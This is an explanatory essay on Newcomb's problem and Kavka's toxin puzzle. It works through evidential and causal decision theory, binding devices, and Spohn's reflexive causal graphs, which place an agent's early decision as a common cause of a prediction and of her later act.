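# Reflexive causal models as formal accounts of precommitment and planning ahead

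## Why can it pay to decide before a prediction is made?

Decision theory usually studies what an agent should do now, when the result depends partly on things outside the agent's control. But sometimes an agent decides in advance what to do later, and another act looks better when the time comes. Reflexive causal models, which are used for such cases, are diagrams of causes and effects in which the agent's own decision appears as a cause, separate from the act that follows from it. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, used these diagrams to argue that people who choose by the effects of their acts should, in certain cases, carry out a plan even though doing so leaves them somewhat worse off at the time. It is less clear whether the diagrams justify keeping to the plan when nothing forces the agent to, or only describe an agent who does.

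Most of the examples come from two thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's winnings depend on a prediction of what the agent will do, while in the toxin puzzle they depend on a scan of what the agent intends to do.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this except his forecast, and nobody can change the contents now.

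| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The chapter *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) interprets this as a record of 90 percent accuracy, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists several other writers who use the same figure. Neal also argues that a predictor could be accurate enough to create the puzzle just by sorting people into categories and knowing how often people in each category had taken one box in the past. Only near-perfect prediction would require something fantastic, such as a simulation of the agent's thoughts.

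Most people who take one box leave with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with a thousand, so it seems better to take one. But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, which is a reason to take both. After *Scientific American* ran a column on the problem in 1973, readers sent in many letters. By Nozick's count, reported in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, 89 of the first 148 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and most of the rest rejected the story as impossible.

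### Two theories and their verdicts

In both evidential and causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, here in dollars, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act counts as better if it is a sign of something good. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts with efficacious ones. Usually the same act is both, but in Newcomb's problem one-boxing is auspicious and two-boxing is efficacious.

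Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The evidential values are then:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So evidential theory recommends taking one box by a wide margin. It would do so even if the predictor were barely better than a coin flip. If *R* is the predictor's accuracy, taking one box has the higher value whenever *R* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000, or *R* > 0.5005.

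Neal points out that this calculation assumes nothing else the agent knows bears on the forecast. She has to use everything she knows, so the 90% figure is right only if that assumption holds. Neal discusses a game-show contestant who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what it contains, so evidential theory, like causal theory, recommends taking both boxes.

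For the causal calculation, let *p* be the agent's probability that the predictor expected one box. Her act cannot alter a forecast that lies in the past, so *p* is the same whichever act she is considering:

One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*. The predictor's accuracy does not enter into it.

Causal theorists admit that they will probably leave with $1,000 while the one-boxers get rich. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that nobody can help being disadvantaged by such a scheme. Spohn, who gave that reply for decades, came to find it "self-pitying". Meacham (2010) objects in *Binding and Its Consequences* that the reply shows that causal theory is consistent with itself, which nobody had doubted.

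### Drawing the difference as a graph

A causal graph makes it easier to see where the theories disagree. Its nodes are variables, such as whether a person smokes, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In a standard example, a gene gives people both a desire to smoke and a high risk of cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Arrows run from the gene to smoking and from the gene to cancer, but no arrow connects smoking and cancer. Because of this common cause, smokers get cancer more often than other people do. If we observe that somebody smokes, we can infer that she probably has the gene, and expect cancer. We can instead set the variable by intervention, which means deleting whatever normally determines it, giving it a chosen value and following the arrows that lead out of it. If an outsider made her smoke, we would learn nothing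 about her genes, and her risk of cancer would not change.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines the two theories in these terms, with *A* for the act and *U* for the utility. An evidential agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among those who in fact do *a*. A causal agent picks the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if an intervention set *A* to *a*. In the smoking case, most people side with the causal agent, because you enjoy smoking, it does no harm, and giving it up will not change your genes. Nozick described a similar case, in which a man gives up an academic career for baseball because a taste for scholarship would be a sign that he had inherited a fatal disease, and called the man's reasoning "perfectly wild".

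Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw one version in which the common cause is the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. Arrows run from the predisposition to the prediction and the act, and from both of those to the money. Observing that the agent takes one box makes a one-boxing predisposition likely, and therefore makes it likely that the opaque box is full. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the prediction keeps its earlier probability. The act then affects the money only directly, and taking the second box adds $1,000.

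### What a binding device is worth

The causal verdict depends on the act coming too late to affect the prediction. Some of the *Scientific American* readers noticed this and wrote that their choice would depend on whether the predictor made his forecast before or after they had begun to think about the problem. If he made it after, they would try to settle on one box before he did so. Some of them also hoped to change their minds at the last minute, and Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. Neal gives his participants ample time to think once the boxes are full, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast.

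Suppose the agent hears about the game the day before the predictor examines her, and a lawyer offers her a contract under which she forfeits $5,000 if she takes both boxes. This is a binding device, an external arrangement that removes or penalises a later option. If she signs, taking both boxes will leave her $4,000 worse off than taking one, so when the time comes, taking one box will be the better choice even under causal theory, and she will never have to pay the penalty.

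Should she sign? Signing is an act like any other, and a causal theorist assesses it by intervening on it. The difference is that an arrow now leads from the act to the prediction. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor expects one box if she signs, and *r* the probability that he expects it if she does not. Without the contract she will take both boxes, and she knows it. Her causal expected winnings are:

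If she signs: *q* × $1,000,000

If she does not sign: *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the predictor learns of the contract and stays 90% accurate, *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1. Signing is then worth $900,000 to a causal decision theorist, and not signing is worth $101,000. She should therefore pay the lawyer any fee below $799,000 to stop herself from making the choice that causal decision theory would otherwise require the next day.

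That sum depends on the device influencing the forecast. If the predictor read the contract and trusted it completely, *q* would rise to 1 and signing would be worth $1,000,000 to her, $899,000 more than not signing. If the contract stays secret and he has no other way of detecting it, *q* equals *r*, and signing loses her the $1,000 in the transparent box. To break even, *q* has to exceed *r* by only 0.001. Sjölander reaches the same ratio by imagining a policy-maker who can choose which decision theory a whole population will follow, and who cares about how much money people take home. Causal theory does better than evidential theory in Newcomb's problem only if the change of theory shifts the probability of a two-box forecast by less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is again 0.001 with these prizes.

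An agent cannot always influence a predictor, even an accurate one. Meacham describes a predictor who makes his forecast before the agent is born. He may be just as reliable, but no contract she signs can affect his forecast, so a causal theorist who can bind herself will still take both boxes and get $1,000. More generally, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that which policy looks best to a causal theorist in advance depends on how early she imagines choosing it and on how the predictor works.

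It also matters that the agent knows which game she will face. In his 2022 blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one box before the forecast should do so. He is much less sure that she should commit herself just in case she ever meets such a predictor. He describes a variant, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this variant, but those with a standing commitment to one-boxing in the original get $1,000, and those without it get $1,001,000. A reader replied that trustworthiness is rewarded far more often than it is punished in real life. That is probably true, but it makes the value of a standing commitment depend on how common each sort of predictor is, which an agent who already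 knows about tomorrow's game doesn't need to consider.

Her position is still odd. Under causal theory, she should make sure before the forecast that she takes one box, but an hour after it, if she has not yet bound herself, she should take both and not bother with the lawyer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this inconsistency against the theory, though they report that some of its defenders accept it as rational.

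### The toxin puzzle

In Newcomb's problem nothing stops the agent from hiring the lawyer. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case in which the rules forbid it. In the story told by Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which you have every reason to trust, will check whether you have the intention. You do not have to drink anything to be paid. If you succeed, the money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking arrives, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. (Spohn retells the story with a prize of $10,000 and a few hours of sickness. The reasoning does not depend on the sum, and Kavka's million is the one used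 here.)

Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the money depends only on intending to drink the toxin. By tomorrow afternoon the scan is over and drinking can only make you ill, so causal decision theory recommends not drinking, whatever the scanner found. You can foresee this tonight, and if you plan to change your mind later, you don't now intend to drink, and the scanner will show it. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, because you have no reason to drink.

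A binding device would solve the problem if the billionaire's contract allowed one. You could promise to drink to someone who will never release you from the promise, sign away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would give you a reason to drink tomorrow and so let you intend it tonight. By causal reckoning, the device would be worth $1 million minus the harm of a day's sickness. But the contract rules out all such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so you have to form the intention without them.

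Whether that is enough depends partly on what binding is. Meacham distinguishes two kinds. An agent may have an extra option, an act available now that takes her straight to the result of a whole course of action. Or she may have resolve, which means she always carries out the plans she makes. Extra options plainly help a causal theorist. Resolve, he argues, does not help an agent who always follows her decision theory. If the plan agrees with the theory, she would have acted that way anyway, and if it conflicts with the theory, she cannot carry it out and still be that kind of agent. Schwarz comes close to the same view when he describes a bound agent as an automaton who, at the boxes, no longer decides anything and only executes the plan. Yet hiring a lawyer or a hitman helps only because it makes the later act certain enough, early enough, for the predictor or scanner to detect. This leaves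 open whether a decision made in time could have the same effect with nothing outside the agent to enforce it.

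## How does a causal model represent an early decision?

A contract that penalises two-boxing is valuable because signing it changes the predictor's forecast. Spohn thinks that a decision can also change the forecast without a contract, and that philosophers have overlooked this because their causal graphs leave out the decision.

An ordinary graph of the toxin puzzle has four variables: whether you drink, how you feel afterwards, what the scanner reads at midnight, and whether you get the prize. Drinking is an action node, a variable that the agent sets directly. Spohn calls the other three occurrence nodes, which the agent has beliefs about but can influence only indirectly, if at all. One arrow runs from drinking to sickness and another from the scan to the prize, and nothing connects the two pairs. In this graph, drinking only makes you ill, so you should not drink.

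If the graph also had an arrow from drinking to the scan, everyone would agree that you should drink. But that arrow would run from tomorrow afternoon back to tonight, and Spohn considers backward causation absurd. He still defends the graph with the extra arrow, because he thinks the arrow can represent something other than backward causation.

### Adding the decision

The scanner detects intentions, but neither of these graphs has a variable for an intention. Spohn adds one, called a decision node, which stands for the mental state of being decided. Strictly, each value of a decision node is a whole state of mind, made up of beliefs, desires and the intention they lead to. For the toxin puzzle, two values are enough, being decided to drink and being decided not to drink. Many writers use "decision node" for the act itself, and Spohn complains that this blurs the difference between deciding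 and acting. He calls a graph with decision nodes *reflexive* because the agent who uses it reflects on the causes of her own acts.

There are two places where the decision could go, Spohn argues, and they give different graphs:

Late decision: decision → drinking → sickness; scan → prize

Early decision: decision → drinking → sickness; decision → scan → prize

In the late graph, you decide tomorrow, in front of the glass. The scan is over by then, so your decision affects only whether you drink, and the sensible decision is not to. But Spohn points out that you were asked to have decided by midnight, which is what the early graph represents. There, your decision affects both the reading tonight and the drinking tomorrow, and both arrows run forward in time. Since the prize outweighs the sickness, you decide to drink, and the next day you do so without further thought.

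Numbers make the difference easier to see. Take Spohn's prize of $10,000 instead of Kavka's million, count the sickness as a loss of $1,000, and suppose that the scanner is right 95% of the time, whether or not you have the intention. Suppose also that you always do what you have decided to do. An early decision is then worth:

Decide to drink: 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,500

Decide not to drink: 0.05 × $10,000 = $500

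At a late node the reading already exists. Let *s* be your probability that it was positive:

Drink: *s* × $10,000 − $1,000

Do not drink: *s* × $10,000

Drinking loses $1,000 whatever the scanner read, so the scanner's accuracy doesn't affect the late comparison, just as the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect a causal theorist's comparison of one-boxing with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Accuracy matters a little in the early comparison. With these amounts, deciding to drink is the better early decision as long as the scanner is right more than 55% of the time.

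### Why an act can have only one decision

In Spohn's general definition, a reflexive decision graph has action nodes, occurrence nodes and decision nodes, and its arrows never form a loop. Each action node has exactly one parent (a variable with an arrow leading directly into it), and that parent is a decision node. Each decision node has at least one action node among its effects.

In the causal model, only a decision should lead directly into an act, because a person can make an act depend only on things he knows when he acts. Spohn's example is a man who has lost his glasses. He would find them fastest by looking in the fridge if they are in the fridge and in the office if they are in the office, but he can't follow that rule because he doesn't know where they are. There is no general list of what a person knows when he acts, but according to Spohn he always knows his own state of mind.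 Anything else that influences an intentional act has to do so by changing that state.

Spohn deliberately leaves the definition loose in other ways. One decision can settle a whole series of acts. It can also come long before the act, as when people choose in winter where to spend the summer. And it can have effects besides the act, so the early graph can have an arrow from the decision to the scan. Spohn says that his whole argument depends on this last possibility. It is true by stipulation in the toxin puzzle, which includes a scanner. He thinks it is also common in ordinary life, because we read people's intentions in their faces and gestures as well as in what they do, and we find it eerie when someone reveals nothing except by acting.

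The model requires exactly one decision for each act because the graph represents the agent's own view when she first decides, and from there she can't see two decisions ahead of her. She may still end up deciding twice. Spohn agrees that this happens when a woman promises to marry a man, sincerely intending to, and two weeks later decides just as firmly that she won't. But suppose you tell yourself tonight that you will drink, and you also expect to think it over again tomorrow with the glass in front of you. What you do will then depend on tomorrow's thinking. You may predict the result, even confidently, but you haven't settled anything tonight. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, had already drawn this contrast. Either the agent decides now and intends to keep to that decision, or she decides later and for now can only predict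 the result.

Being decided therefore includes the intention not to reopen the question. You may still reopen it, perhaps for a good reason, if you learn something you could never have imagined when you decided. But you can't count on reopening it and still be decided. In 2003 Spohn called the ability to stay decided "commitment power", and thought that different cases demand very different amounts of it. Leaving $1,000 on the table takes hardly any. Ulysses would have needed a superhuman amount to sail past the Sirens unbound, so he was right to have himself tied to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes an amount somewhere in between.

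The model also assumes that at the first decision node the agent is certain which state of mind she is in, so it gives that state a probability of 1. She need not have predicted this state, and she may forget it later. Spohn took this condition from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who had used it to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Two common causes in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's story does not explain how the predictor does so well. The forecast doesn't cause the choice, the choice doesn't cause the forecast, and the match between them is too good to be luck. The remaining explanation is that they have a common cause. In his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells asked how such a cause could influence what a rational person does. He assumed that it could do so only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which one of the acts looks best. Spohn draws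 the result as follows:

Hidden common cause: hidden cause → decision → choice of boxes → money; hidden cause → forecast → money

Eells defended evidential decision theory, but he argued that it recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the argument with a simpler case. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger whenever the million is in the opaque box, and never otherwise. Once you have checked your finger, you know what the box contains, and your choice can't tell you anything more about it. The tickle *screens off* the choice from the contents. Eells thought that a rational agent always has something that works like the tickle, namely her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. The hidden cause can affect her choice only through them, so once she knows them, the choice is no further evidence about the hidden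 cause or about the forecast:

P(forecast | choice, beliefs and desires) = P(forecast | beliefs and desires)

Suppose she notices that she is in a state of mind that goes with a one-box forecast 90% of the time. The opaque box is then 90% likely to be full whichever act she considers, so the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $901,000 for taking both. If the figure is 10%, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. Either way, the evidential calculation now favors two-boxing by $1,000, as the causal one does. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes the error that Eells saw in the usual evidential argument, which starts from a common cause of the forecast and the act and concludes that the forecast depends on the act.

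Huttegger thinks the worst gap in the argument is that Eells never made clear whether the agent is supposed to know the beliefs and desires she has when she starts deliberating or the ones she ends up with. Eells also assumed that a hidden cause can't influence which decision rule a rational agent follows. Neal replies that the debate about Newcomb's problem has shown the opposite about people in general, since many of them make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades despite careful thought. If a predictor can detect which theory someone accepts, knowing her beliefs about the boxes and her desire for money won't screen off her choice unless she also knows which rule she is going to apply. Eells and Sober (1986) later defended evidential theory in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, assuming less about how common causes work and relying more on the nature of rational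 deliberation.

Spohn finds the argument convincing for the graph with the hidden cause. But he asks why the cause has to be hidden. In what he calls his "shamefully simple" suggestion, the decision is itself the common cause:

Decision as common cause: decision → choice of boxes → money; decision → forecast → money

If the predictor is right 90% of the time about what people have decided, deciding to take one box is worth $900,000 and deciding to take both is worth $101,000. These are the same values as for signing and not signing a contract that the predictor finds out about, because the decision has the same position in the graph as the contract did.

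Spohn makes the same contrast with smoking. The smoking gene is a hidden common cause of smoking and cancer, so someone who wants to smoke may as well do so. Now suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn thinks a rational person in that world wouldn't smoke, because she wouldn't have the desire. This is hard to accept, because people usually can't drop a desire just because it is bad for them. It is easier to accept for a decision, since people make decisions for reasons.

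His proposal escapes Eells's argument even though screening off occurs in both graphs. Suppose the agent knows she has decided on one box. Her decision has already had its effect on the forecast, so she should think the opaque box is 90% likely to be full whether she now takes one box or two. Taking both would be worth $901,000 to her. The graphs differ in whether a different *decision* would change the forecast. It would if the decision is the common cause, but if there is a hidden cause, the decision is only a sign of the forecast.

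The rational choice then depends on whether the agent should evaluate her decision or her act. In 2003 Spohn said that the two evaluations can differ, and that when they do, it is rational to maximise the expected utility of the decision. The graph alone doesn't establish this, because a causal theorist can accept every arrow in it and still evaluate the act by intervening on it, which still puts taking both boxes $1,000 ahead. But if the arrows are right, she can't deny that deciding on one box early enough was worth far more than deciding on both.

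In 2003 Spohn claimed only that the agent *may* see her decision as the common cause, because nobody has told her how the predictor works. A hidden cause might explain the predictor's success however early she decides, or the predictor might just have been lucky. The decision also has to come before the forecast, and it is unclear whether someone who first hears of the game at the boxes can have decided by then. Spohn himself thinks this part of his account may be weak.

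### Taking the decision out again

If the reflexive graphs are right, we need to explain why the ordinary ones seemed adequate. Spohn answers that deleting the decision node from a reflexive graph produces an ordinary one. To make this precise, he needs a rule for deleting a variable from a causal graph.

If one variable influences another through a third, and you delete the third, you draw an arrow from the first to the second. If you delete a common cause, such as the smoking gene, its effects remain correlated but the graph no longer explains the correlation, so the rule is to draw an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. An arrow in a small graph can therefore mean either that one variable influences the other or that both have a common cause that the graph omits.

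In a second step, the agent deletes any arrows in her graph that lead into the action node, because she is about to set that node herself. One does the same when intervening. Spohn calls this truncation.

In the early graph of the toxin puzzle, the decision causes both the scan and the drinking. The scan comes first, so if you delete the decision, the usual rule gives an arrow from the scan to the drinking. Truncation then removes that arrow, because it leads into an act. The result is the original graph, in which drinking's only effect is to make you ill, and which doesn't show that the scan and the drinking had a common cause.

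Spohn therefore changes the rule. When you delete a decision node, the new arrows run from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came earlier. For the toxin puzzle this gives:

Reduced early graph: drinking → sickness; drinking → scan → prize

An arrow in a reduced graph can represent a common cause. The arrow between the drinking and the scan in this graph, which seemed to require backward causation, can only represent a common cause, because the early graph has no arrow between the two. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". In Newcomb's problem, deleting the decision leaves a similar arrow from the choice of boxes to the forecast.

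Spohn changes the rule because he thinks timing shouldn't matter here. Suppose the scanner recorded your midnight brain state but gave its reading only after you drank. The usual rule would then draw the arrow from the drinking to the reading, and truncation would leave it in place. Yet the causal structure is the same in both cases, because your decision causes both the reading and the drinking, and neither of those causes the other. Spohn concludes that the arrow should survive in both cases. A causal theorist who intervenes on acts would instead remove it from both, since drinking doesn't influence the reading in either. Spohn keeps the arrow because he wants the smaller graph to preserve what the larger one contained about the effects of deciding, which is a good reason for someone who already thinks the decision is the thing to evaluate.

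Given the changed rule, the reduced graph ranks the options exactly as the early graph did. You always do what you have decided, so the people who drink are just the people who had decided to drink, and the scanner gives 95% of them a positive reading. It gives a positive reading to 5% of those who don't drink. The values are:

Drink: 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,500

Do not drink: 0.05 × $10,000 = $500

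Deleting a late decision adds no arrow between drinking and the scan, because drinking is that decision's only effect. The probability of a positive reading is *s* whether or not the agent drinks, so not drinking is again $1,000 better.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

In the 1970s Spohn argued that a model of a decision should not contain the agent's probabilities for the acts she is choosing between, a principle he called "no probabilities for acts". An agent forms an intention from her beliefs and desires. She may then believe that she will do what she intends, but this belief comes from the intention and so can't help her form it. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the same principle with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Others disagree, and Huttegger finds it natural to assume that people can assign probabilities to their own future acts while they deliberate.

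In an ordinary decision model, the principle means that each act has its own set of probabilities. The model includes the probability of a positive reading if you drink and if you don't, but not the probability that you will drink. So nothing in the model can cause the act, because an arrow into drinking would require probabilities of drinking given each value of the variable the arrow comes from.

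Reflexive models break the principle, since every act in them has a cause. Spohn came to think that this had to be allowed. People predict their own behaviour all the time. He is quite sure, for example, that he will brush his teeth tonight and drive on the right tomorrow. If people can use beliefs and desires to explain and predict what others do, it would be strange if they couldn't do the same for themselves. An agent who has decided to drink, and is certain of it, must also be certain that she will drink.

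This certainty causes a technical problem. The probability of a positive reading if she doesn't drink is usually defined as the probability that she doesn't drink and the reading is positive, divided by the probability that she doesn't drink. If she is certain to drink, this means dividing by zero. The reduced model avoids the problem. When Spohn deletes the decision node, he also deletes the agent's certainty about her state of mind and everything that follows from it, including her certainty that she will drink. He keeps the 95% and the 5%. To define such figures properly, he suggested in 2003 starting with a small positive probability for every option and letting it shrink towards zero.

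The agent has probabilities for her own acts in the reflexive model, but in the reduced model she has none for the act she is deciding on. Spohn maintains that the reduced model contains everything she needs for choosing. The reflexive model adds only her belief that she is in this particular situation and what follows from that belief. This is why he still counts himself a causal decision theorist, since he keeps the principle but applies it to a different graph.

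The two models match only on the assumption that people always do what they have decided. Suppose instead that someone who has decided to drink sometimes fails because her throat closes up. She is practically certain that she has decided to drink, so if she finds that she hasn't drunk, the likely explanation is that her throat closed up, not that she decided against it. Even then, the probability that the scanner gave her a positive reading is about 95%. Drinking is then worth $8,500 and not drinking about $9,500, which reverses the ranking. Spohn's definition rules this out by giving probability zero to any act that is irrational in the agent's state of mind, although in telling the story he allows that the drinker's throat may revolt.

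Slips are also a problem for Eells's argument. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's case of two prisoners who each decide whether to betray the other. Each believes that their choices are closely correlated, although neither influences the other. If neither ever slips, a prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about his partner from his own act. But if the two also tend to slip together, his act gives him evidence about his partner that his beliefs and desires did not.

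Neither toxin graph includes the choice between deciding tonight and deciding tomorrow. Spohn noticed this in 2003 and said that you should decide at whichever time gives the higher expected utility. If you decide tonight to drink, you can expect $8,500. If you wait until tomorrow to decide, you won't drink, and you can expect $500 if the scanner correctly finds no intention 95% of the time. A later project that Spohn led at the University of Konstanz treats when to decide as a separate decision, under the name "commissive rationality". The models described here assume a fixed position for the decision node, and they have only one such node because Spohn has no settled rule for cases with several. You can use these models to calculate the expected utility of deciding early, but you also have to be able to decide early.

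## When does an early state of mind count as a decision?

The early node in a reflexive graph stands for a state of the agent that precedes the predictor's forecast and influences both that forecast and her later act. The arrows don't show whether this state is a decision, a disposition she has never thought about, or her own forecast of what she will do. Spohn's argument for one-boxing depends on its being a decision, since only a decision, of the three, is something she could have chosen for its effect on the predictor.

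### Three people who will take one box

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara will play Newcomb's game tomorrow, and all three will take only the opaque box. Anna has heard the rules, thought about them and settled on one box. Ben has heard nothing about the game, but he never bothers to take small sums, so he will leave the $1,000 when he sees the boxes. Clara knows the rules and thinks she ought to take both boxes, but she always loses her nerve at such moments, so she expects to take only one.

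A good predictor who examines Anna, Ben and Clara tonight will fill the opaque box for all three. But only Anna has done anything in order to get the million. Ben acquired his temperament long ago and for other reasons. Clara will take one box because of her weak nerve. She expects to do so because she knows about that weakness, but the expectation doesn't cause her choice. The toxin scanner would give different results for Anna and Clara, because it detects intentions and Clara has none. Newcomb's predictor has no reason to care how people come to take one box, so his success is weaker evidence of an early decision than the scanner's would be.

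Spohn's imaginary world in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer is a good test of the difference. Count cancer as a loss of 100, and smoking as a gain of 5 for someone who craves it. Suppose the craving raises the risk of cancer from 10% to 60%, whether or not she smokes:

No craving, no smoking: 0.1 × −100 = −10

Craving and smoking: 0.6 × −100 + 5 = −55

Craving without smoking: 0.6 × −100 = −60

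It is best not to have the craving, which is why Spohn thinks a rational person wouldn't smoke. But if someone who already craves cigarettes abstains, she goes from −55 to −60, not to −10, so she may as well smoke. Spohn's conclusion holds only for a person whose desire would disappear once she understood what it does. Anna's decision is like that, since she would have decided otherwise if the predictor had rewarded two-boxers. If a smoker could lose her craving through a course of hypnosis, her decision would be whether to take the course.

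Sjölander's model contains another early node of this kind, a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows. This theory and her beliefs about the world together determine her act. The theory is an option for Sjölander's imagined policy-maker, who chooses one for a whole population, but for an agent who already follows a theory, it is a fact about her.

Self-forecasts need more care, because Spohn thinks that predicting and choosing are sometimes the same. In one of his examples, an agent who knows her own fears is certain that she won't hike through Devil's Gorge. If fear controls what she does there, Spohn doesn't count staying away as an action, only as an event she must take into account. Habits are different if she could drop them for a good reason. A forecast that she will follow such a habit is incomplete unless it includes her going along with it when the time comes. Spohn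 admits that psychology doesn't support such a sharp distinction. If an agent expects to do whatever looks best tomorrow, given what she then believes and wants, Spohn says that we can describe this equally well as a prediction or as a conditional intention. Either way, he says, she has deferred the decision until tomorrow. If the early node contains only this kind of self-forecast, the real decision comes later.

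### Committed all along

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, people learn the rules after the boxes have been filled. Spohn himself raises the objection that a graph with an early decision can't represent this situation. The toxin puzzle requires an early decision, but someone who first learns the rules in front of the boxes can apparently decide only then.

Spohn replies that an agent who starts deliberating late may still have decided early. Perhaps she was committed to one box all along and finds this out by deliberating. She was decided early enough "simply by being rational", and the predictor presumably noticed how consistently rational she was. Spohn compares her commitment with beliefs that people have never thought about. You have probably never asked yourself whether polar bears live in the wild in Africa, but your answer has long been settled. He also trusts that if you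 observe yourself, you will find that reflection often just reveals a decision you had already made. He concedes that being decided without ever having considered the matter "sounds strange", and that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he insists it is the only one. It doesn't affect his account of the toxin puzzle.

The comparison with beliefs is less helpful than it looks. You can answer the question about polar bears at once because the answer follows from other things you believe, such as that they live in the Arctic. For the comparison to hold, one-boxing would have to follow just as directly from being rational, and whether it does is the point in dispute. Spohn's own history doesn't fit his suggestion well either. He reports that he was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper. It is hard to believe that a predictor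 examining him in the 1980s should have forecast one-boxing because he was committed to it all along.

Neal's general objection is that his participants may have thought about the problem before they enter the room, but they are free to think again and may reach a different conclusion. He means "free" in the everyday sense, which is compatible with determinism. He thinks Spohn's suggestion that reflection only reveals a latent view contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and end up with a quite different one.

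A defender of Spohn could answer that anyone who changes her mind was disposed all along to change it. If determinism is true, that must be right in a sense, but in the same sense people were committed all along to every impulse purchase they made. This is a disposition, and calling it a decision adds nothing. The belief about polar bears supports the same reading, since having it before you considered the question was mostly a matter of being ready to give a certain answer. So the late-informed agent may well have been in an early state that the predictor could detect, but she is in Ben's position, not Anna's.

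Schwarz instead reads Spohn as proposing that we all bind ourselves to one-boxing in advance, in case we ever meet such a predictor. The early state would then be something a person had chosen. But someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem can't have bound herself to anything about it, and Spohn writes of discovering a commitment, which doesn't sound like binding oneself. The proposal is a better fit for people who have read about the problem. If you settled on one box in a philosophy class ten years ago and haven't reopened the question, you did decide early, even though you had no idea that anyone would ever make you the offer.

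### A decision as a process

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the strangeness by denying that a decision happens at a single moment. They think that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices have to fit together over time, and that this lets a predictor foresee her choice. Her decision is a process that runs from the predictor's interview to when she takes the boxes, and she may change her mind several times during it. They offer this as a friendly amendment to Spohn, which treats the common cause as the first stage of the process without claiming that she had finished deciding by the interview.

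Viger and colleagues use a golf swing as an analogy. Golf teachers insist on a good follow-through. It can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a golfer can't hit the ball well unless her whole swing is one that ends in a good follow-through. Viger and colleagues imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons as two-boxers do. Either she has hit the ball well or she hasn't, and in both cases she spares her shoulder by stopping once the ball is gone. She plans her swings accordingly, hits one bad shot after another, and can't understand how decision theory misled her.

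The swing analogy works because a person can't easily separate the two halves of a swing, which is over too quickly to reconsider. Newcomb's players have plenty of time to reconsider, and Neal raises this objection against both Spohn and Viger and colleagues. The earlier and later stages of a decision also don't always match, since the predictor that Viger and colleagues describe is wrong 1% of the time.

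What the player knew at the interview also matters. If she already knew the rules, the first stage of the process could include a real choice to take one box. If she hadn't heard of the game, that stage consists of her character, memories and habits of reasoning, which don't count as choices just because they later lead to one. Viger and colleagues extend their account to a prediction made in the remote past. They say that the predictor then follows a long chain of causes, and that only the very end of it consists of the player's own states of mind. In that case the common cause is not part of her deciding.

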